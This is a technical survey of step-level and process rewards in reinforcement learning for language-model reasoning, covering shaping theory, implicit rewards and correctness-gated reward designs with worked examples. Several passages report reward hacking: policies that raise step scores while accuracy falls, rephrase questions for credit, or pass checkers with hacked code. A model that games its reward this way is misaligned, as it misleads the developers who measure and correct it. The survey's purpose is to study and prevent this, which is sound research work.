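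The experiments used about 8,000 problems from MATH, with eight attempts per problem, and a PRM trained on PRM800K. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Starting model | Before training | Answer checks only | PRM only | PRM, plus answer checks on a tenth of problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
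| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

The PRM alone did about as well as answer checks alone, and the runs that used it needed about 30% as many training steps to reach the same accuracy on a MATH test set. Combining the two did best throughout. Its largest gain over answer checks, 5.0 points on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, is less reliable because 4.5 of those points came from AMC23, a benchmark with only 40 questions. The gains on the other two models, 3.8 and 2.7 points, are smaller but don't depend on AMC23 in this way. All the figures come from the best saved version of each model, so runs that later deteriorated look better than they were at the end.

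The advantage of the minimum over summing is much clearer. With the same PRM, training on summed scores collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the model averaged about 30, down from 39.5 at the start. Training on the minimum score stayed stable for 200 steps. At step 270 of the PRM-only run, however, the step scores rose while accuracy fell sharply. *Stop Summation* reports that every PRM-only run eventually ended in some form of reward hacking.

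Gadetsky and colleagues later used PURE with their own PRMs and had mixed results. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored an average of 4 points higher when trained with their unsupervised PRM than with answer checks. But taking the minimum delays reward hacking without preventing it. In two of the runs with a PRM trained on step labels, reward hacking set in so quickly that they couldn't evaluate the model.

It also lets one false alarm lower the score of a whole solution. If a PRM wrongly flags 2% of correct steps, a flawless ten-step solution has an 18% chance of containing a flagged step, and a flawless forty-step solution has a 55% chance. Shao and colleagues put the share of wrong labels in PRM800K at about 20%, so false alarms are a realistic worry. A policy that makes a mistake and then repairs it, as in line 7 of the fraction problem, also gets no credit for the repair, because the repair comes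 after the worst step.

### Rewarding progress

Setlur and colleagues instead reward each step by how much it changes the chance of success. Suppose an attempt starts with a 0.5 chance of reaching the right answer, and the chance is 0.8 after the first step, 0.3 after the second and 0.6 after the third. The step rewards are then +0.3, −0.5 and +0.3. The first and third steps get the same reward because they raise the chance equally, although the third starts from a worse position. A useless remark doesn't change the chance, so its reward is zero.

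They argue that this suits training better than judging whether each step is mathematically correct. A policy that is still looking for an approach may need trivial or even wrong steps to reach the answer.

As with Math-Shepherd's completer, the score depends on which model finishes the solution. Setlur and colleagues call this model the prover, written μ, to distinguish it from the policy in training, π. They train a verifier, called a process advantage verifier, to predict the prover's progress, and they update the policy with

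$$Q^{\pi}(s_h, a_h) + \alpha\, A^{\mu}(s_h, a_h)$$

Here s_h is the text before step h and a_h is the step. Q^π is the policy's chance of success after the step, A^μ is how much the step changes the prover's chance of success, and α is the weight on that change.

Using the policy itself as the prover only makes the ordinary reinforcement learning update larger, because that update already compares each step with what the policy would normally achieve from the same point. This holds on average and for exact values. In practice, training relies on a handful of attempts, so better estimates of the policy's chance of success can still make the updates less noisy. VinePPO, covered in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, obtains these estimates by averaging over continuations sampled from the current policy. *GRPO-VPS* (2026) instead tracks how the probability the model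 assigns to the correct answer changes as it reasons. It reports higher accuracy than both GRPO and training with a PRM, and outputs about a third shorter.

A very strong prover is no better, because it can solve the problem from almost any step, so its chance of success differs little between good and bad steps. When Setlur and colleagues rewarded steps by a strong prover's raw chance of success, the policy learned to do nothing but rephrase the question. A very weak prover is equally uninformative because it fails from every step.

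They get provers of intermediate strength by letting the policy make K attempts and counting a success if any of them is right. If the policy's chance of success is p, this prover's chance is 1 − (1 − p)^K. Consider a good step that leaves p at 0.3 and a bad one that leaves it at 0.1:

| Prover | After the good step | After the bad step | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy itself | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
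| Best of 4 | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| Best of 32 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

In the search experiments, where the verifier guided the choice of steps without any training, best of 4 did better than best of 2 or best of 32. In the theory, the prover's ranking of the steps also mustn't conflict too much with the policy's own. A prover that meets this condition can help the policy even if it is weaker than the policy.

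Setlur and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Gemma models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters on MATH, and progress rewards gave test accuracies more than 7% higher than outcome rewards alone. The smaller model reached the outcome-only accuracy in a sixth as many training iterations, although this comparison leaves out the continuations needed to train the verifier. The best prover for both models was a fixed 2-billion-parameter model that the policies overtook within a few updates. The trained policies also solved more of the problems that the original model had failed to solve in 256 attempts, probably because useful steps earn credit even when the attempt fails.

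### Potential-based shaping

Reward shaping, which means adding rewards for getting closer to a goal, caused problems in reinforcement learning long before language models. Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) recount a 1998 experiment with a simulated bicycle. The learner got a reward for riding towards the goal but no penalty for riding away, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

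Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe. They attach a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state s, which for a language model is the question plus the text so far. The extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less and is often 1 in training on reasoning. With extra rewards of this form, the policies that are best for the shaped reward are exactly those that are best for the original one. The potential can be a poor guide to progress without breaking this guarantee, although it may then slow learning down. Extra rewards of any other form can change which policy is best, unless something more is known about the task.

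When γ is 1, every attempt must end, and the potential must be zero once it has ended. When the extra rewards are added up, the potentials then cancel from one step to the next. The calculation below shows this for the earlier example, using the chance of success as the potential.

| Point in the attempt | Potential | Extra reward on reaching it |
|---|---|---|
| The question | 0.5 | none |
| After step 1 | 0.8 | +0.3 |
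| After step 2 | 0.3 | −0.5 |
| After step 3 | 0.6 | +0.3 |
| The end | 0 | −0.6 |

The extra rewards add up to −0.5 for every attempt at this question, however long it is and however good its steps look, because every attempt starts from a potential of 0.5. Shaping therefore can't favour one attempt over another.

In GRPO, adding the total shaping reward to each attempt's reward has no effect, because subtracting the group mean removes it. Shaping works only as step-level credit. The shaping rewards from a given step onwards add up to minus the potential just before that step, so the step's return is the outcome minus the chance of success before it. This gives each step its own baseline without changing the training goal. If the attempt succeeds, the three steps receive 0.5, 0.2 and 0.7. If it fails, they receive −0.5, −0.8 and −0.3. Averaged over many ways of finishing, step 2 receives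 0.3 − 0.8, or −0.5, which is its true effect.

A typical step bonus, such as 0.1 for every line that a PRM approves, has no such guarantee. Unlike in the bicycle example, an attempt never returns to an earlier state, because text only grows. Any undiscounted step bonus can therefore be written as a difference in potential, with the potential equal to the bonus collected so far. But the bonus fails the condition on the potential at the end of the attempt, because the policy keeps what it has collected. Forty approved restatements of line 3 would earn 4 points, compared with 1 for a right answer. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that repeated bonuses can favour longer attempts, and that even a one-time bonus for reaching a milestone can change which attempts the policy prefers.

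Meeting the condition would mean taking back the whole bonus at the end. If the step scores exist only to help the policy find right answers sooner, this is valuable because it guarantees that they won't change which policy is best. If the designer also wants sound reasoning behind the right answers, that guarantee is a drawback, because the reward has to change which policy is best.

Recent methods mostly use the theorem as a guide to the form of the reward. Setlur and colleagues cite it, but they credit each step only with its own progress and subtract nothing at the end. *TACO* (2026) rewards agents when a tool improves their answer. Its step reward has the right form, but the paper claims no full guarantee because GRPO normalises rewards across the group. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) treats shaping as an ideal, since the true chance of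 success is unknown. *SHAPE* (2026) makes the discount depend on length to discourage long reasoning that makes little progress. This deliberately favours shorter attempts, which standard shaping would not do.

Papers give different accounts of what happens when the potential changes during training. According to *Length Value Model* (2026), the standard guarantee no longer applies directly if the potential is updated along with the policy. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) cites a 2012 proof that the guarantee still holds when the potential changes. The proof covers rewards that use each state's potential at the time the learner reached that state, so it doesn't extend to arbitrary bonuses that vary over time.

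### Implicit process rewards

Most of the methods so far use a step grader trained before reinforcement learning begins. PRIME, from *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), updates the grader throughout training, using only final-answer checks.

It builds on *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), which shows how to get token scores from a model trained only on outcomes. The grader is itself a language model, π_φ, and PRIME compares it with a frozen reference model, π_ref. The reward for token y_t is

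$$r_\phi(y_t) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}$$

where y_{<t} is the text before the token, including the question, and β is a constant. Suppose β is 0.1. If the grader gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the reference gives it 0.3, the reward is 0.1 × log 2, or about +0.07. If the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.4, the reward is about −0.14.

The token rewards add up to the same log-ratio for the whole response, because logarithms turn products into sums. Training fits this total to the outcome, making it high for right answers and low for wrong ones. The total then splits into token scores without step labels or step boundaries. When *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* added Math-Shepherd's step labels to the training data, the grader didn't improve.

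Process Reward Learning, a method Zhang describes, starts from an objective that rewards success and penalises straying from a reference model. Under that objective, the ideal reward for a step is its advantage under the best policy. The log-ratio between the best policy and the reference gives this advantage, so in theory an ideal grader would measure progress, as progress rewards do. But the training data constrain only the total reward, so a real grader can get the total right while dividing it badly between tokens.

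In PRIME, the policy, the grader and the reference all start as copies of one model, so every token reward is initially zero. In each round, the policy writes several attempts at each question and a program checks the answers. PRIME then updates the grader on these attempts. Finally, it computes returns from the token rewards and the outcome rewards separately, and updates the policy with their sum.

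Cui and colleagues trained a model based on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and compared PRIME with the same algorithm using outcome rewards alone. PRIME raised the final training reward by 6.9% and reached the outcome-only level in 40% of the steps. Each step took 680 seconds instead of 531, so PRIME reached that level in about half the time. Test accuracy improved less in more demanding comparisons, by 3.7% after 800 steps and by 4.4% with sixteen attempts per question instead of four.

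Updating the grader proved essential because a fixed grader became steadily worse at telling right attempts from wrong ones as the policy changed, while an updated one improved. A grader that started as a copy of the initial policy also beat one the researchers had first trained on 500,000 extra examples. Cui and colleagues suggest that the copy did better because it had learned only from the policy's own attempts.

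PRIME still needs a known answer for every question. Its training method also assumes that each outcome is either right or wrong. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) identifies this assumption as a limitation when extending implicit rewards to agents.

PRIME compared potential-based shaping with its default method, using the same grader for both. The shaping version subtracts the grader's running total before each token from the outcome reward. The default adds the outcome reward to the sum of the grader's token rewards from that point to the end, and it did much better. The two formulas differ only in that the default includes the grader's total for the whole attempt, which shaping would subtract at the end. That total is a learned outcome reward, and it can rank one right answer above another. Some of PRIME's gain may therefore come from a more finely graded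 score for the whole attempt rather than from better credit for individual steps.

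## Paying for steps only when the format and the final answer are right

Most of the methods above give credit for good steps in every attempt, including the ones that fail. Many other designs gate the process reward, so that steps earn credit only if the attempt meets some condition. Two especially common conditions are that the output follows the required format and that the final answer is right. Checking these adds little work, because the training software already does it for the format and outcome rewards.

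The format gate is there because a program has to find the steps before it can score them. In the interleaved format, the program compares the text between each pair of answer tags with the recorded answer for that position. If the model omits the tags around its first intermediate answer, the program treats the second answer as the first, and every later comparison is off by one place. Correct steps are then marked wrong, and wrong steps may match by accident. Giving such an attempt no reward keeps these meaningless scores out of training.

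The answer gate gives no step reward to an attempt that reaches a wrong result, even if the program can find its steps and they look good. Without the gate, such an attempt can earn as much as one that solves the problem if step rewards are large enough. But the gate also leaves good work in failed attempts unrewarded, so Agrawal and colleagues do the reverse and use step scores only when every attempt in a group has failed.

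### A conditional reward for interleaved answers

*Interleaved Reasoning for Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* gives a bonus for intermediate answers only when both the format and the final answer are correct. The total reward is the sum of a format reward, a final-answer reward and this bonus. The first two parts are as follows, with two scaling constants left out.

| Attempt | Format | Final answer | Total before any bonus |
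|---|---|---|---|
| Valid format, right answer | +1 | +2 | 3 |
| Valid format, wrong answer | +1 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| Valid format, no readable answer | +1 | −2 | −1 |
| Broken format, any answer | −1 | 0 | −1 |

The format gate covers the final answer as well as the steps, so a right answer in a broken format scores lower than a wrong answer in a valid one. This is harsh, but it probably matters only early in training. In the paper's runs, the format reward levelled off much sooner than the accuracy reward, so broken formats soon became rare.

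The bonus is worth at most 0.5. An attempt can earn it only if its format is valid and its final answer is right, and only while accuracy across the current batch of questions is holding up. The paper tries three ways of counting the intermediate answers:

- All-or-none pays 0.5 if every intermediate answer is right and nothing otherwise.
- Partial credit splits the 0.5 equally between the intermediate answers and pays for each right one.
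- The time-discounted count pays 0.5 for a complete set. For an incomplete set, it pays more for answers that come early.

For an incomplete set, the time-discounted bonus is

$$\frac{0.5}{n}\sum_{j}\frac{1}{k_j}$$

where n is the number of recorded intermediate answers. The sum runs over those the model gave, and k_j is the position at which the model first gave answer j. With four recorded answers, the three counts compare like this:

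| Right intermediate answers | All-or-none | Partial credit | Time-discounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| First three | 0 | 0.375 | 0.229 |
| Last three | 0 | 0.375 | 0.135 |
| First only | 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Last only | 0 | 0.125 | 0.031 |

All-or-none gives the same bonus, zero, to a near miss and a complete failure. Partial credit distinguishes them, but it gives 75% of the bonus for three correct answers out of four, which weakens the incentive to get the last one right. The time-discounted count also gives some credit for partial success, but its bonus more than doubles when the fourth answer is correct too. It gave the best accuracy of the three, and the paper uses it in its main experiments.

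The bonus mostly separates right attempts from one another. A right answer in a valid format scores 3.5 points more than a wrong one before any bonus, so even without the answer gate, no wrong attempt could score as high. The gate would still matter in a group where every attempt is wrong, because GRPO can reinforce the best of several wrong attempts as strongly as a right answer. The main experiments used Proximal Policy Optimization, which doesn't rescale rewards within each group, but some models were also trained with GRPO.

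### The CX-Mind reward and four attempts

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CX-Mind*, adapted this scheme to a model that answers questions about chest X-rays. For a multiple-choice question, the model considers each option in turn, thinking and then giving a verdict, and finishes with its choice. For an open question, it lists possible diseases, assesses them one by one and gives a final diagnosis. The reward for an attempt is

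$$R = 0.2\,R_{\text{format}} + 0.8\,R_{\text{final}} + R_{\text{proc}}$$

R_format is 1 if each piece of thinking has an answer directly after it and the output ends with an answer, and 0 otherwise. For a multiple-choice question, R_final is 1 for the right option and 0 for any other. R_proc has two parts. The first measures how closely the wording of each piece of thinking overlaps with a reference text, summed over the steps. The second is 0.2 if every intermediate answer matches the reference, and 0 otherwise.

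The overlap score for a step is 0.3 times BLEU-1 plus 0.7 times ROUGE-L. BLEU-1 measures how many of the model's words also occur in the reference. ROUGE-L measures the longest series of words that the two texts share in the same order, not necessarily side by side. Both range from 0 to 1. An attempt receives R_proc only if its format is valid, its final answer is right, and accuracy is above its running average.

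Suppose the model makes four attempts at a multiple-choice question, each with three steps before the final answer. Attempt A gets the right answer, and its steps overlap well with the reference. B also gets the right answer, but its steps overlap less. C's steps overlap as well as A's, but it picks the wrong option. D gets the right answer but leaves out a required format tag.

| Attempt | Format | Final answer | Text overlap | Intermediate answers | Reward | Advantage |
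|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.8 | 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 | 0.2 | 2.4 | +1.39 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.8 | 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 | 0 | 1.6 | +0.42 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | 0 (gate closed) | 0 (gate closed) | 0.2 | −1.27 |
| D | 0 | 0.8 | 0 (gate closed) | 0 (gate closed) | 0.8 | −0.54 |

The update makes A much more likely and B slightly more likely, and it reduces the likelihood of C most. Without the answer gate, C would also get 1.4 for its steps and score 1.6, the same as B. The advantages would then be +1.41 for A, zero for B and C, and −1.41 for D. Training would treat a right and a wrong diagnosis as equally good, and it would most reduce the likelihood of a right diagnosis with a missing tag.

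Even with the gate, step rewards can turn a right answer's advantage negative. With only the format and final-answer rewards, A and B would score 1.0, D 0.8 and C 0.2, giving D a slightly positive advantage of +0.15. Adding the gated process reward raises the group's average and makes D's advantage negative, even though D itself is unchanged. The same can happen to a well-formatted right answer whose steps overlap poorly with the reference.

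The effect is strong here because the process reward is large. A correct final answer adds 0.8 regardless of the number of steps, while each step can add as much as 1 for its wording. In A, the steps add 1.4, more than the format and the answer combined. Similarity to the reference therefore determines most of the ranking among correct attempts.

Li, Zhang and colleagues describe the process reward as feedback after each thinking-answer pair. But their training algorithm sums the step scores into one reward per attempt, so GRPO assigns credit to the attempt as a whole. The interleaved-reasoning scheme also scores the whole attempt after it ends.

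### Gates built by multiplication

*CX-Mind* writes its gates as conditions. A designer can get the same effect by multiplying the process reward by the outcome, since anything times zero is zero. Li, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *StructReward*, do this for models that answer questions about images, such as geometry diagrams and charts:

$$R = 0.10\,R_{\text{fmt}} + 0.25\,R_{\text{right}} + 0.75\,R_{\text{right}}\,R_{\text{rule}}\,(1 + 0.15\,R_{\text{cons}})$$

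R_fmt, R_right and R_cons are 1 when, respectively, the format is valid, the answer is right, and the last step's result agrees with the reported answer, and 0 otherwise. R_rule is the share of steps whose results match a reference solution. When the answer is wrong, only the format term remains, so a wrong attempt scores at most 0.10. A right attempt with perfect steps scores 0.10 + 0.25 + 0.75 × 1.15, or about 1.21. A right attempt scores at least 0.25 even with a broken format and no matched steps, so it always outscores a wrong one.

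The format requires exactly one block of reasoning, with steps numbered consecutively from 1. Each step must put its result in a box, and the final answer needs its own box. The formula doesn't multiply the process reward by R_fmt, but the matching still depends on this layout because the program compares only the boxed results. To teach the policy the layout, Li, Sun and Zhao first train it on 5,000 solutions written this way.

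The matching program goes through the policy's steps in order and looks for each result in the reference. It treats 0.5 and 1/2 as equal, and each reference result can match only one step. Because R_rule is an average rather than a sum, padding the solution with unmatched steps lowers the reward.

Averaging creates the opposite incentive, though, which is to leave out steps that might not match. An attempt in which four of five steps match has an R_rule of 0.8 and receives a reward of 1.04 if everything else is right. Deleting the unmatched step raises the reward to 1.21. If the reference ends with the final answer, a single step stating that answer would also receive 1.21, because all of the attempt's steps match. The initial training on solutions with 3 to 12 steps and the penalty for moving away from the resulting policy make such short solutions less likely, but nothing in the reward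 itself prevents them.

The next table applies all three schemes to the same four attempts, with advantages in brackets. It assumes that only the first of B's three intermediate answers is right, that the interleaved-reasoning scheme uses the time-discounted count, and that all conditions on training progress hold.

| Attempt | CX-Mind | Interleaved reasoning | StructReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: right, good steps | 2.4 (+1.39) | 3.5 (+1.08) | 1.21 (+1.54) |
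| B: right, weaker steps | 1.6 (+0.42) | 3.17 (+0.91) | 0.64 (+0.20) |
| C: wrong, good steps | 0.2 (−1.27) | −0.5 (−0.87) | 0.10 (−1.05) |
| D: right, broken format | 0.8 (−0.54) | −1 (−1.12) | 0.25 (−0.70) |

The interleaved-reasoning scheme scores A and B almost the same and gives D the lowest score. CX-Mind and StructReward put a much larger gap between A and B and rank D above C. A designer who trusts the step scores may want the larger gap. If the step scores are unreliable, a small gap between correct attempts is safer.

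StructReward raised average accuracy on four benchmarks by 3.6 to 4.4 points for three sizes of Qwen3-VL, compared with the same models before any of the method's training. That training also includes an initial stage on worked solutions and extra exercises in spotting errors. The experiments that remove parts of the method all keep the gated reward, so they don't show how much the gate or the step scores contributed.

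*HaPRL* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) goes further and multiplies the whole outcome reward by the process score. It trains models to answer questions by zooming in on parts of a large image, and a judge rates each search against a record of how a person searched the same image. A wrong answer gets a reward of 0, and a right one gets a reward equal to its search score. If three right attempts score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 and a fourth is wrong, the advantages are about +0.98, +0.98, −0.74 and −1.23. In this example, training discourages the right answer that followed a poor search about 60% as strongly as the wrong answer. Chen and colleagues want this because such right answers are often lucky guesses, but it makes training rely heavily on the judge's ratings. A practical benefit is that the judge only has to run on right attempts.

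*Right in the Right Way* (2026) instead gates the reward from an automatic checker, multiplying it by the score of a discriminator, a model that judges whether an output resembles human demonstrations. On a coding task where the policy could easily fool the checker, adding the two scores still rewarded hacked solutions, while multiplying them brought the reward to zero once the discriminator detected the hack. On bug fixing, the choice made little difference.

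### Why a smaller weight is not enough

In GRPO, keeping the step reward in every attempt but giving it a small weight helps only in groups that contain both right and wrong attempts. When all attempts in a group have the same outcome, only their step rewards differ, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weight, so a weight of 0.01 has the same effect as a weight of 1.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied this in *GDPO*, using a length reward instead of a step reward. They trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics, with 1 point for a right answer and 1 for staying within 4,000 tokens. Keeping a response short is much easier than solving the problem. In a similar run with a smaller model, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 updates, while correctness fell at first.

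Lowering the weight on the length reward to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often responses ran over the limit, and only 0.25 made a clear difference. Liu and colleagues then kept the full weight but gave the length reward only for right answers. With GRPO, accuracy on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination rose from 50.2% to 53.3%, and the share of responses over the limit rose from 2.1% to 29.2%. This shifted training away from length and toward correctness, as intended. But accuracy fell by about a point on three of the other four benchmarks and stayed the same on the fourth, so the condition didn't reliably improve accuracy under ordinary GRPO.

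It worked better with their own algorithm, GDPO, which normalises each reward separately within the group before adding them. This preserves differences that can disappear in a sum. In the ungated CX-Mind example, B and C both score 1.6, so GRPO gives them the same advantage. Normalising the format, answer and process rewards before applying the same weights gives about +0.15 for B and −0.34 for C. D still comes last at −1.33, so separate normalisation solves only part of the problem. With GDPO, rewarding length only when the answer was right raised accuracy on the same examination from 53.1% to 57.7%.

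The weight also cancels out when every attempt is right, and the answer gate doesn't help because every attempt passes it. The step scores then determine the whole update. If four right attempts have process scores of 0.91, 0.91, 0.90 and 0.90 and are otherwise equal, two get an advantage of +1 and two get −1, although a difference of 0.01 may well be noise. Supporters of gated rewards see it as a benefit that such a group produces an update at all, since GRPO with outcome rewards alone gets no training signal from it.

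### How strict the gate should be

A multiple-choice answer is simply right or wrong, but a program can pass nine tests out of ten, and a diagnosis can name one disease and miss another. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ReCode*, compared different degrees of strictness for code. An earlier version of their paper called the method Posterior-GRPO, because it looks at a program's reasoning only after the program has run. The reward is

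$$R = R_{\text{fmt}} + R_{\text{out}} + \mathbb{1}(R_{\text{out}} = 1)\,R_{\text{proc}}$$

R_out is 1 only if the program passes every test, and the symbol before R_proc is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. R_proc is a number between 0 and 1 from a reward model that judges the reasoning. To train this reward model, Fan and colleagues had a language model write the reasoning for solutions, then produce improved versions and deliberately damaged ones, such as versions with a factual error or a gap in the logic. The reward model learned to prefer the better version in each pair.

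With this gate, a failed program earns at most 1, and a working program in the right format earns between 2 and 3. If the process score applied to every attempt, a failed program with highly rated reasoning could earn 2, the same as a working program with poorly rated reasoning. A softer gate multiplies the process score by the share of tests passed, so a program that passes nine out of ten tests keeps 90% of its process score.

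Fan and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model with each version for 500 steps. The model trained with the strict gate did best on new programming problems, and the one trained without a gate did worst. Without a gate, the process score rose to nearly 1.0 within the first 50 steps while code quality stagnated. The score rose slowly with the strict gate, and the code kept improving. The early jump is the most convincing part of this evidence, because it shows the policy learning to raise its process score without writing better programs.

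In *H²R*, Tu, Li and Wen (2026) found the same order in mathematics. A right answer receives 0.6 plus up to 0.4 for the quality of the reasoning, and a wrong answer receives nothing. Accuracy was 45.65% with this strict gate, 41.30% with a soft gate and 39.13% with no gate. But only 46 of the dataset's 151 problems were left for testing, so these scores correspond to 21, 19 and 18 solved problems, and the differences could easily be chance. A more informative result is that, without a gate, 34.2% of the wrong responses received a process score of at least 3 out of 5.

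An answer gate is also only as reliable as the check it uses. Most of these problems require a proof of a stated claim, so the policy can copy the conclusion from the question. Tu and colleagues therefore have a language model compare the whole proof with a reference solution. As a result, the gate meant to constrain the reasoning judge also depends on a model's judgement.

CX-Mind has a much looser gate for open questions. The final score is the F1 between the set of diseases the model names and the set on record, and the training algorithm opens the gate for any score above zero. Suppose the record lists pulmonary oedema and pleural effusion, and the model names only the oedema. F1 is 0.67, and with steps as good as A's the attempt gets a reward of 0.2 + 0.53 + 1.4 = 2.13. A complete diagnosis with steps like B's gets 1.6. Even if the first attempt also names four diseases that aren't on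 record, its F1 is 0.29 and its reward is 1.83. The gate stops a wrong multiple-choice answer from matching a right one, but on open questions a poor diagnosis with good steps can still get a higher reward than a complete diagnosis with weaker steps.

Li, Zhang and colleagues don't test a higher threshold, although the general formula for conditional rewards in *GDPO* allows one, such as an F1 of 0.8. Open diagnosis is difficult, so a strict gate might rarely open. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, describes both sides of this trade-off. Making rewards for desired behaviours conditional on correctness stopped a model from raising its reward by giving worse answers. This worked because correctness was also measured by an F1 score, which gave enough partial credit for the gate to open on a fair share of attempts. On a task where nearly every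 attempt scores zero, the gate blocks almost all the step rewards, and the policy has as little to learn from as before.

Another option is to centre the process scores separately for right and wrong attempts, as *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does. A wrong attempt with good steps can then score above other wrong attempts, but wrong attempts as a group gain nothing. Removing the centring lengthened responses to one set of competition problems from about 1,157 to 1,274 tokens on average without making them more accurate. Unlike a strict answer gate, this method can learn from differences between failed attempts, but it again relies on the step scores where no right answer is available to check them.

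For tasks where attempts keep failing the format or final-answer check, *What Broke & Why* recommends training on worked examples first, giving partial credit for the answer, or starting with easier questions. All three increase the number of attempts that pass both checks before training relies on step rewards.

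## When in training step rewards help and when they harm

Some designers withhold step rewards early in training because a policy that cannot yet do a task may learn to pass the easier checks on individual steps and get worse at reaching the final answer.

When a model is asked for the capital of the country where Mount Kilimanjaro stands, naming Tanzania is easier than going on to name Dodoma, so a weak policy will get the first answer right more often than the second. If "Tanzania" earns a reward regardless of what follows, training also reinforces attempts that name the country and then guess the city. *Interleaved Reasoning for Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* cites this preference for local correctness as the reason for its conditions on step rewards.

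With GRPO, the risk depends on how often the policy succeeds, because step scores have the most influence when the policy is very weak or very strong. If it solves every question with a probability of 5%, about 66% of groups of eight attempts contain no right answer. Unconditional step scores then determine the whole update for those groups, however small their weight. At 50% accuracy, only 0.4% of groups contain no right answer. At 95% accuracy, about 66% of groups contain only right answers, and the step scores again determine the whole update for those groups.

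The answer gate removes the problem for weak policies. If only correct attempts can earn step rewards, a policy with 5% accuracy earns them on at most 5% of its attempts, and one with 60% accuracy on at most 60%. Step rewards become more common as the policy improves, without any extra rule. Both interleaved schemes still add a third gate, which depends on training progress.

### The training-progress gate

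The interleaved-reasoning scheme compares accuracy on the current batch of questions, Acc_b, with accuracy on the previous batch. It pays step rewards only if

$$\text{Acc}_b > \text{Acc}_{b-1} - 0.05$$

The 0.05 is a tolerance, so accuracy may fall by just under five percentage points without closing the gate. CX-Mind has no tolerance and uses a longer memory:

$$\text{Acc}_b > \text{EMA}_{b-1}$$

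EMA is an exponential moving average of accuracy on all earlier batches, weighted toward recent ones. For open questions, the F1 score replaces accuracy. In both schemes, this gate opens or closes for the whole batch, while the format and answer gates apply to each attempt separately.

The stated aim of the interleaved-reasoning scheme is for the model to master the main task before it works on the intermediate answers. But both gates compare the policy with its own recent past, so they measure improvement, not competence. The table applies both gates, along with a simple competence gate that opens at 50% accuracy, to four made-up cases.

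| Case | Previous batch | Moving average | Current batch | Interleaved reasoning | CX-Mind | Competence gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak policy, steady | 6% | 5% | 6% | open | open | closed |
| Weak policy, getting worse | 10% | 12% | 7% | open | closed | closed |
| Strong policy, steady | 90% | 90% | 89% | open | closed | open |
| Strong policy, one bad batch | 92% | 90% | 86% | closed | closed | open |

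The interleaved-reasoning gate would also stay open while accuracy slid from 60% to 30%, as long as it lost only one point per batch.

Chance also has a large effect on whether the gate opens. The published settings use batches of 16 questions with eight attempts at each. Suppose the policy stays at 50% accuracy. If the eight attempts at a question always succeed or fail together, a batch has only 16 independent results, and the gate opens about 57% of the time. If all 128 attempts are independent, it opens about 79% of the time. The true figure is between these two, so the gate would open on most batches even if the policy learned nothing.

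CX-Mind's moving average starts at zero, so a single right answer in the first batch is enough to open the gate. If each update keeps 90% of the old average and the policy is steady at 60% accuracy, the average is 6% after one batch, 39% after ten and 53% after twenty. Ordinary batches pass easily until the average catches up with the policy's accuracy, after which about half of them fail. The gate is therefore most likely to be open at the start of training, even though it is meant to hold back step rewards until the policy is ready.

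### What the two ablations found

The interleaved-reasoning paper tested its conditions by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model under five reward schemes. The training questions came from Knights and Knaves, a set of puzzles about who is lying, and MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts. The model did not train on the other three benchmarks, GPQA (science), MMLU (general knowledge) and MATH (mathematics). The table gives accuracy in percent.

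| Step rewards | Knights and Knaves | MuSiQue | GPQA | MMLU | MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.7 | 70.0 | 30.8 | 42.9 | 28.8 | 41.6 |
| Unconditional | 31.3 | 64.0 | 30.3 | 40.9 | 29.3 | 39.2 |
| Conditional, partial credit | 49.8 | 69.0 | 46.5 | 43.9 | 29.8 | 47.8 |
| Conditional, all-or-none | 51.3 | 69.5 | 47.5 | 45.5 | 30.8 | 48.9 |
| Conditional, time-discounted | 53.3 | 71.0 | 48.9 | 46.0 | 31.3 | 50.1 |

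Unconditional step rewards lowered the average score across five tests by 2.4 points, but this is weak evidence of harm because a drop of that size could easily be chance. The tests from GPQA, MMLU and MATH had 198 questions each, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 points. Averaging over all five tests reduces the standard error to about 1.4 points, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 2 points if the runs are independent.

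The gains from conditional rewards, at 6.2 to 8.5 points, are too large to explain that way, but they are very uneven. With the time-discounted version, scores rose by 17.6 points on Knights and Knaves, by 18.1 on GPQA, and by 1.0 to 3.1 on the other three tests. GPQA scores also varied a lot between training algorithms. Without step rewards, the interleaved model scored 30.8% with Proximal Policy Optimization, 40.9% with GRPO and 27.0% with REINFORCE++. Some of the 18-point gain may therefore come from a baseline run that scored low by chance.

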